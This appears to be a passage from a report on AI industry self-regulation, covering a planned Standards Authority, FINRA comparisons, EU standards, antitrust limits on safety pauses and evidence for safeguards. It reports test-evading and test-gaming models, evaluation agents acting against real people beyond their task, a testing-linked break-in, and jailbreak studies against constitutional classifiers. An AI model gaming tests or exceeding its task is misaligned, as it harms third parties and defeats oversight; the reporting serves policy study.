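The White House was interested at first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cites a Bloomberg report that officials were reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An executive order got as far as a draft. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

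The three companies were already talking. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* dates their discussions to before 12 September, when Amodei called on developers to coordinate testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days after that call. By late September the companies had a tentative name and a list of tasks. The body would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
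- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The third task could matter most, because the existing commitments leave so much for each company to interpret. The fourth would help with the White House accord, which requires each signatory to hire an auditor, though nobody has defined what qualifications an auditor needs.

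The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, already tests some models, but some members doubted it had the resources for the job. The group also had not settled who could join. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

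Candidates under discussion for the top posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a former science adviser to President Biden. For scientific adviser, the group had considered Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet contacted some of the candidates. By early December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch or a chief executive.

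Smaller competitors have good reason to worry about who will write the benchmarks. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, AFP reports. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest rivals deciding what they are. A test that costs ten million dollars to run would be a small expense for Google but might ruin a startup. Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this by exempting every model below the frontier, but a company close to the frontier would still depend on its competitors' decision about where to set the cutoff.

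### What FINRA can do that a private body cannot

According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members, and it oversees more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 individual brokers. Its examiners visit each firm at least once every four years, and more often if the firm looks risky. In 2023 it imposed nearly $90 million in fines.

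These powers come from statute. A firm that deals in securities with the American public must generally belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts it out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments.

| FINRA's power | What makes it work | What a purely private AI body would have |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Federal law | Companies can stay out or resign |
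| Binding rules | SEC approval | Rules for those who agree to them |
| Examinations | Members must hand over records and answer questions | Whatever access members grant by contract |
| Fines | A disciplinary process with appeals to the SEC and the courts | Penalties that members accept by contract |
| Expulsion | Firms outside FINRA cannot deal with the public | Expelled companies can go on releasing models |

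A contract could give an AI self-regulatory body quite strong formal powers if members agreed to open their records, pay fines and stay for a fixed term. But every company would have to consent to those terms in advance, and the companies most likely to need inspecting have the least reason to agree.

FINRA's history suggests a partial way around this. A 1938 law created the framework for its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, and membership was voluntary until Congress made it compulsory in 1983. Staying out was expensive, though, because the law allowed members to refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. Customers and governments could put similar pressure on AI developers by buying only from members. Insurers could charge outsiders more, much as nuclear insurers take account of ratings from INPO, the nuclear operators' institute.

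Courts have also taken SEC supervision seriously. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges were concerned about a private organisation exercising government power without government control. That objection would not apply to an AI body without any supervisor, but only because the body would have no government power.

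FINRA's record is mixed despite these powers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers the records of about 1.2 million financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Around half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those who did found another in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

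The study does not show how much difference FINRA makes, because every adviser in it was under similar rules. There might have been far more misconduct without FINRA. But it does show that a regulator with the power to ban people can still leave many repeat offenders at work. The study was possible only because FINRA keeps a public database of complaints and punishments, and nothing similar exists for AI developers.

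FINRA also missed a fraud of about $7 billion by the financier Allen Stanford, who sold certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. A special committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings about him between 2003 and 2005. FINRA's staff doubted that they had authority to act, because they doubted that the certificates were securities. The SEC, which had also been warned, did not stop Stanford until 2009. An AI body could have the same problem if its remit covered only tests before release and the danger arose while a company was using a model internally.

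The Council on Foreign Relations raises two further problems with copying FINRA. FINRA's inspectors have never had to handle findings that were themselves national security secrets, but an AI body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. And although FINRA's public governors outnumber those from industry, the public governors' interests can shift over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

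Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The risk of political interference is real, but FINRA, though a private body, still depends on the state because its authority over its members comes from a federal law.

### How a formal standard comes about

Formal standards bodies are slower and follow stricter procedures. ISO and the IEC, two international organisations made up of national standards bodies, have a joint committee on AI. For each project, experts from companies, universities and governments write drafts and debate comments until no important group still opposes the draft. The national bodies then vote, and a draft passes only if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The process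 commonly takes about three years.

The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to keep track of what it is doing. An organisation must assess its risks, consider how its systems could affect people, put someone in charge, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation can leave some out if it records why.

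Independent firms, not ISO, certify organisations. The firm examines the organisation's documents, interviews staff and checks that the routines operate in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one, and several large cloud companies also hold them.

The certificate covers the management system and does not show that any particular model is safe. Suppose Larkfield, the software developer in the earlier example, decides to accept a high risk of its model helping with cyberattacks. It can keep its certificate if it assesses the risk, records the decision and has the right manager sign it, because the standard sets no limit on dangerous abilities and specifies no test for them. Larkfield can also choose which parts of its business to certify, so customers have to check the certificate's scope. Knowing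 that a supplier keeps proper records is of some use to a hospital choosing between two suppliers, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk.

Europe needed standards that do more than ISO's, because companies will use the European standards to show that they comply with the AI Act. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021, and in 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission's research centre pointed out that existing international standards tend to address risks to the organisation's own objectives, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

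A European standard goes through these stages:

1. A working group of experts writes a draft.
2. National bodies collect public comments on the draft and vote on it, in a stage called the enquiry.
3. The experts deal with the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks it against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

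After the last step, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirements. They can still challenge the company, but they have to show what is wrong.

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the first of them, on quality management, reached the enquiry stage only in October 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC decided to hand the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts and to let standards skip the second vote if the first went well. Their new target was the end of 2026. The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, partly because companies had no finished standards to follow.

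The shortcuts save months but remove one of the stages where national bodies can object. Even with them, the method suits hiring software much better than frontier models, which can change a great deal during a single enquiry. This is one reason the EU used a code of practice for general-purpose models.

### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 in *Bias baked in* (2025). Of these, 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies, fewer than one in ten came from civil society, and most of the rest were academics. The group has a cause to promote, but its count is consistent with the usual complaint that companies dominate technical committees. Unlike large companies, most charities cannot pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years.

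A count of seats does not measure influence very well. The experts on JTC 21 write the text, but national bodies vote on it. EU law also gives groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment a right to take part, though not to vote. Vote counts are an incomplete measure too, because the people who write the first draft decide much of what the others debate.

An American case shows how one side can distort a standards vote by packing the meeting with its supporters. In 1980 a committee of the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states copied into law, had recommended allowing plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited about 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where members voted 394 to 390 to reject the proposal. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that the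 steel company in the case could be liable under competition law. The jury had found that the company subverted the association's process, even though it broke none of the association's rules and acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic pipe was unsafe.

Companies respond that nobody else knows enough to write the rules, and for frontier AI they are largely right. The Council on Foreign Relations, whose writers include former AI officials from NIST and the National Security Agency, agrees that expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Hassabis adds that a testing body would need industry money to pay for talent and computing power. Critics without access to a model can easily propose tests that are impossible to run or don't measure anything useful.

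Knowing how to build a test and deciding how much danger the public should accept are separate jobs. An engineer at OpenAI may be the best person to explain how often a model breaks into a practice network, but has no special authority to say what rate is acceptable, and OpenAI has money at stake in the answer. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes dividing funding along these lines, so that only non-industry money pays for defining "safe" and "tested", while companies pay for shared testing tools. It compares industry funding of the definitions to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

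This split seems the best answer to the dispute, but it would need funding from a neutral source. None of the accounts of the planned Standards Authority mentions such funding.

### What competition law allows

Companies that agree on safety rules are usually competitors, and agreements between competitors face close scrutiny under competition law. In the United States, the main provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification.

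An agreement to pause AI development looks a lot like that. Each company would promise its rivals not to develop or release certain products. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

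- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court may condemn it automatically.

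For a pause to work, companies need to know that their rivals have really stopped, so they need firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. Unfortunately, these are also the best evidence against the pause, because a lawyer for the other side could use each to prove that an agreement exists.

Arguing that the pause protects the public might not help developers in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and an industry may not decide otherwise. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought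 the product. A company's lawyers may still not want to take the risk, because a company that loses must pay three times the damages.

The question reached a court within days of Amodei's call for a slowdown. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* reports that four paying users filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) notes that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs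 do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public support for the same idea is not proof of one.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Both criticisms have some merit, because leading companies have the most to gain from a pause that freezes everyone's current position, and a broad exemption could also cover deals unrelated to safety.

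Most safety cooperation does not need an exemption that broad. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave companies more room than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Warning a rival about a flaw, publishing a common test or certifying auditors does not in itself limit what anyone sells. Legal uncertainty can still deter companies from cooperating. Just Security blames fear of competition law for the lack of a coordinated response to model copying, although Bloomberg found that three companies were sharing at least some information about it. The antitrust agencies can advise on a particular plan, but they often take months.

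Rivals may also agree to do too little. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The three could clean it better than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so. AI developers could similarly settle on a weak common test and promise each other not to go beyond it. A safe exemption would therefore have to let companies agree on a minimum while leaving each free to be stricter.

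Some options are narrower than a general waiver. Lawfare suggests that Congress create a protected zone for safety work, modelled on the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also say when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause. The agencies have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several submissions raised AI safety. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law was already enough, so business opinion is not settled either. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that stop to comply with a law are not conspiring.

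Without federal oversight, the planned Standards Authority lacks some protection from antitrust suits as well as the power to punish. FINRA can discipline brokers partly because Congress gave it that job and the SEC oversees its work. If three AI companies set up a private body and it tells a fourth not to release a model, the fourth can sue. The body could safely publish tests and certify auditors, but a rule barring members from releasing models that fail would be much closer to the kind of agreement that courts condemn.

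## What research on risks and safeguards do the schemes draw on?

These codes usually draw on published lists of risks and safeguards, on how aviation, nuclear power and finance manage danger, and on tests of what AI models can do. The rules usually differ from the papers they are based on, often by leaving out a number that the papers gave.

### Lists of risks and safeguards

A company writing a safety framework needs a list of things that could go wrong. The best-known public one is the AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT released in August 2024. They collected 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications and sorted them into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, social and environmental harm, and failures of the AI systems themselves. The average source mentioned only about a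 third of the 23 subdomains within these domains, so a company that relies on a single older list will probably miss many risks.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers start from a broad catalogue like this and drop a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. Most published frameworks instead start from a few predefined categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

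The MIT group has also listed safeguards. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted all but 16 into four categories.

| Category | Measures | Share | Largest group within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing, 127 |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management, 125 |
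| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure, 44 |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering, 38 |

These figures show how often people recommend a measure. Saeri and colleagues did not assess whether the measures work or what they cost. The counts also depend on how finely each document divides its advice. A NIST guide to generative AI supplied 203 measures and a British government guide 170, together 45 per cent of the list.

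The UK government wrote its guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, for the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and asked developers to publish their own safety policies before the meeting. The guide's first topic was "responsible capability scaling", which meant setting danger thresholds in advance and tying safeguards to them. Sixteen companies promised to do this at Seoul six months later, and the EU then built the idea into its code. The 13 documents in the MIT count include both the guide and a draft of that code, so one idea can be counted twice and look as if two groups of experts had reached it independently.

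The same term can also mean different things in different documents. All 13 documents recommend risk management, but Saeri and colleagues found that the documents define it differently or not at all. "Red teaming" also covers many methods, with little agreement on who should do it, so two companies can sign the same pledge to red-team their models and do quite different things.

### Methods from aviation, nuclear power and finance

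In aviation, the regulator decides how much risk is acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Campos and colleagues call such a limit a risk tolerance. They think regulators should, in principle, set one for AI through a democratic process. Until then, they want each developer to publish its own, for example "no more than 10% chance per year" that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

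Nobody can measure a yearly probability directly from a model, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into the two numbers that SaferAI wants in a framework. A key risk indicator tracks the danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a key control indicator tracks the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. Banks have long used similar indicators to watch for fraud and failed transactions.

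Suppose Larkfield, the software developer, will accept at most one serious intrusion a year that its model made possible. Its experts estimate that criminals will ask for help with 1,000 serious break-ins a year, and that one in ten of the criminals who get help will succeed. If the filters block a share *b* of the requests, Larkfield stays within its tolerance when

1,000 × 0.1 × (1 − *b*) ≤ 1

so the filters must block at least 99 per cent. If the next model raises the criminals' success rate to one in two, the filters must block 99.8 per cent. Once Larkfield has fixed any two of the tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the filters, the third follows. Campos and colleagues point out that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks and can't simply order better ones. In practice, a developer can mostly adjust only how capable a model it builds or releases.

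Most of the numbers in Larkfield's sum are guesses, which is a weakness of the method. Nuclear engineers estimate risk by drawing trees that trace a fault forward to its consequences or an accident back to its possible causes. They can put figures on many of the branches because pumps and valves have failed before. For AI, Campos and colleagues propose structured surveys of experts, who might judge which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points. The experts' answers would be informed opinion. The sum also leaves out repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the filter, a criminal who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting past it at least once.

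The aviation industry also learned much of what it knows from crashes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that AI developers may not be able to learn the same way, because some harms could be global or irreversible, abilities can improve unpredictably, and a model might hide what it can do. The arithmetic is still worth doing because a company has to write down its guesses, where others can challenge them.

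SaferAI scored companies' frameworks against the Campos method and found that they had copied the if-then structure but mostly left out the risk tolerance. The tolerance justifies the other two numbers, and without it a company cannot show why its filters should block 99 per cent of requests rather than 90. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that emerging safety practices at the frontier often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. For example, several developers measure a model's danger against competitors' models, but a model that is no more dangerous than its rivals may still be unacceptably dangerous.

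The borrowing has worked better in governance. Campos and colleagues recommend that a named person be responsible for each risk, that an independent audit team be free to challenge decisions, and that the board oversee senior managers. The four layers of the White House accord follow much the same pattern.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that developers test models for specific dangerous abilities and use the results to decide on further training and release. Within about a year, all three companies had published frameworks that relied on such tests.

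In January 2024, OpenAI published an early study of whether GPT-4 helps people create biological threats. OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to work out steps in creating one. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study was too small to tell whether GPT-4 helped a little or not at all.

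Later results were harder to dismiss. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model's help scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's danger threshold, so it released the model with stronger protections. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 for similar reasons. The if-then rule did lead companies to act, although they did so because they were unsure about the danger and had not proved it.

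Testing has since become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Governments are trying to agree on better methods. A network of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union finished its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

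The tests themselves can also cause harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents had internet access, as a real attacker would. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began to monitor runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By the start of October, it could resume most of its evaluations. A pledge that requires testing should therefore cover how companies contain the models they test, which the early pledges did not.

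### One filter, from study to clause

The main protection Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 was a filter, and the rule requiring such protection came before the research on how to provide it. Anthropic had already promised in its October 2024 policy that models past certain danger thresholds would be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them.

In January 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of "constitutional classifiers", separate AI models that check users' questions and the main model's answers against a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In a test of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get around the main model's safety training, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent.

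Sharma and colleagues also invited people to attack the system. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and none found a "universal jailbreak", a single trick that would get full answers to all ten forbidden questions. But this prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. When Anthropic put an improved version online for the public to attack in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels within days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

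The EU's Code of Practice, which followed in July 2025, gives filtering of inputs and outputs as an example of a suitable safeguard. Such filters are older than Anthropic's study, so the clause does not rest on that study alone, but comparing the clause with the study shows how much of the research a rule keeps.

| | Anthropic's study | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Mainly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Also cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |
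| Attack | 10,000 generated prompts; 183 people | "Adversarial pressure" |
| Result | 4.4% of generated prompts succeeded | Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" |
| Cost | More refusals, more computing | Not stated |
| Whom it commits | Nobody | Every signatory of the safety chapter |

The clause now applies more widely, and a public authority can ask a company to justify its filter, but the measurement is gone. The drafters had good reason to leave 4.4 per cent out of the code, since better attacks would soon have made the figure meaningless. They could still have required every company to report its own figure, obtained by a common method. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes one such method for misuse safeguards, in which a developer states what the safeguard must withstand, gathers evidence that it does so, and plans how to keep checking after release.

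The wider reach creates its own problem, because the study tested requests for information about weapons. A filter can recognise a question about nerve gas fairly easily, but manipulation is much harder to detect because each message may look harmless.

### How strong is the evidence?

Filters against misuse are among the better-studied safeguards, and there is other evidence that they have improved. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports AISI's finding that its testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable, and protection varied between companies. Needing several hours of expert work will deter a casual user but not a determined group, which can also share any jailbreak it finds.

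Bengio and colleagues reach a similar judgement about technical safeguards in general. They find that attacks have become harder, but that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Several layers of protection work better than one. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the real world or how much harm people will do with it there. The industry itself is hardly more confident. In its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum calls frontier safeguards "nascent" and sets out the known limits of those its members use or are researching.

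The evidence for many organisational measures is mainly that experts support them. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that leading developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, restrict how people use models, allow outside audits and red-team their models. This agreement helps explain why nearly every code includes these practices, but it doesn't show how much harm any of them prevents. On "enterprise risk management", 26 per cent answered "I don't know", more than for any other practice.

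Safety frameworks have even less evidence behind them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence. Many safeguards would also be hard to evaluate because their proposers did not say which risks they were meant to address. Only seven of the 13 documents in the MIT count explicitly link their measures to risks.

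Governments that act early on AI risk may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Companies can revise a voluntary code quickly, but this is an advantage only if they record how their safeguards perform and publish the failures along with the successes.

### Which risks research neglects

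*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Sruly Rosenblat, examined what companies study. It found that 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, about one in eight, dealt with safety or reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

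Strauss and colleagues found that company research had increasingly concentrated on work done before release, particularly on testing models and making them follow human intentions, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, had declined. They also found large gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation, addictive design, false answers and copyright. Counts of papers are an imperfect measure of effort, since a company may study fraud on its platform intensively and publish nothing, but others can't use unpublished work to write rules.

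In a narrower count, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams (2024) looked at 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents. They found few or none on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, and doubted that companies' incentives to study these dangers would grow much.

Governance documents also have gaps. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and found that 73 mentioned transparency, 68 justice or fairness, and 47 privacy. Later company frameworks largely leave these topics to other codes and laws. Protection against conflicts of interest is one of the rarest safeguards. Saeri and colleagues found only eight such measures, in three of their 13 documents, compared with 127 measures for testing and auditing. This gap matters for self-governance because the people who decide whether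 a model is safe often gain from releasing it.

### Do companies choose the risks they can already test?

Critics suspect that companies limit their frameworks to risks for which tests exist, and there is some support for this. OpenAI's April 2025 framework makes measurability one of its conditions for tracking a risk, and Cohere left out loss of control partly because research methods were immature.

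Ease of testing can't fully explain which risks the frameworks cover, though. Researchers had standard tests for bias and false answers well before they had good ones for help with biological weapons, yet the frameworks mostly leave both out. Companies included biological weapons because the harm could be enormous, and then paid for studies to measure the risk. Many frameworks also include loss of control, for which the tests are still poor. Severity seems to explain the choice of risks better than ease of testing does. Companies may also prefer to cover future dangers rather than harms their products are causing now, for which customers could sue, but the counts of papers can't show whether they do.

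Companies reply that a rule needs something measurable, which is true of thresholds, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a company has crossed one. But a company can commit to useful work on a risk before it can measure it, so the argument does not justify leaving the risk out of the framework altogether. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which insiders and outsiders look for hazards nobody has listed, and want companies to promise not to suppress what the outsiders find. A framework could also require staff to report incidents, and it could limit a model's access to the internet until tests improve. An auditor could check whether a company was doing each of these things without knowing the probability of a disaster.

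### Dangers that arise before release

Most of the tests and filters described so far protect the public from a finished product. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. The institute is especially concerned that risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, also places the gaps in training and evaluation cycles.

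Companies usually use a new model internally before releasing it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period lasts weeks or months, and that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model, which has advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A rule that requires tests before release would not cover this internal use. The newer rules in California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the EU code require developers to plan for its risks.

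AISI offers to work with developers on good practice, drawing on three years of testing, but does not want to impose requirements. It hopes the results could later feed into formal standards. Developers have begun to publish their own proposals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, proposes isolated environments during research, close monitoring while staff use a model, and defences against misuse after release.

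OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House accord, also borrows from older industries. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are full, evidence-backed arguments about how much risk a system poses. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that is hard to foresee.

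A safety case also needs a reviewer who can reject it. Nuclear operators submit theirs to a regulator that can refuse a licence and has an idea of how much risk is too much. AI has no agreed equivalent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the control of AI, including the lack of controls on training and internal use. The first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

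## Why would competitors keep to a common safety rule?

Safeguards take money and time, and a rival that skips them may release its product first. Companies sometimes use them anyway, often for selfish reasons.

### What a company gains from restraint

When outsiders cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, they blame the whole industry for one company's accident. The 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and shares in other chemical companies fell too, as Lenox (2003) notes in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*. A careful company therefore gains if its competitors become more careful.

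People may generalise about AI even more readily. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments with about 1,400 people, some of whom read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In the second experiment, readers thought worse of AIs in general after an AI assistant misbehaved, but not of humans in general after a human assistant did. The participants were making moral judgements about an imaginary AI, not about companies, so the results support the idea of a shared reputation only indirectly. A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's internal testing led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported alarm inside and outside the AI labs, which wanted the government to step in.

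The threat of a law can motivate companies more than bad publicity. McEntaggart and colleagues cite research by Héritier and Eckert, who found that possible government action did more than damaging campaigns to determine how strict an industry's own rules were. In an experiment by Van Koten and Ortmann, the threat of punishment was enough to improve self-regulation. But companies have to believe the threat. The British government gave pub-owning companies a deadline to stop treating their tenants unfairly, and when they missed it, gave them another chance. The companies made no more progress, and the government imposed a legal code in 2016.

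A company that expects a law also has a reason to set its own rule first. If legislators copy what it already does, it will have paid most of the cost of complying before its rivals have. As Lenox notes, following a voluntary standard also gives the company some legal protection, because courts often judge conduct against such standards.

According to research that McEntaggart and colleagues cite, peer pressure works best in small industries whose members are alike and closely connected. Executives who meet regularly can praise the companies that do well and embarrass those that don't, as executives of American nuclear operators do. In AI, some of the pressure comes from employees. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who signed a petition on pacing AI development: "To survive, we must coordinate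 to slow down the race."

### An invented example with two companies

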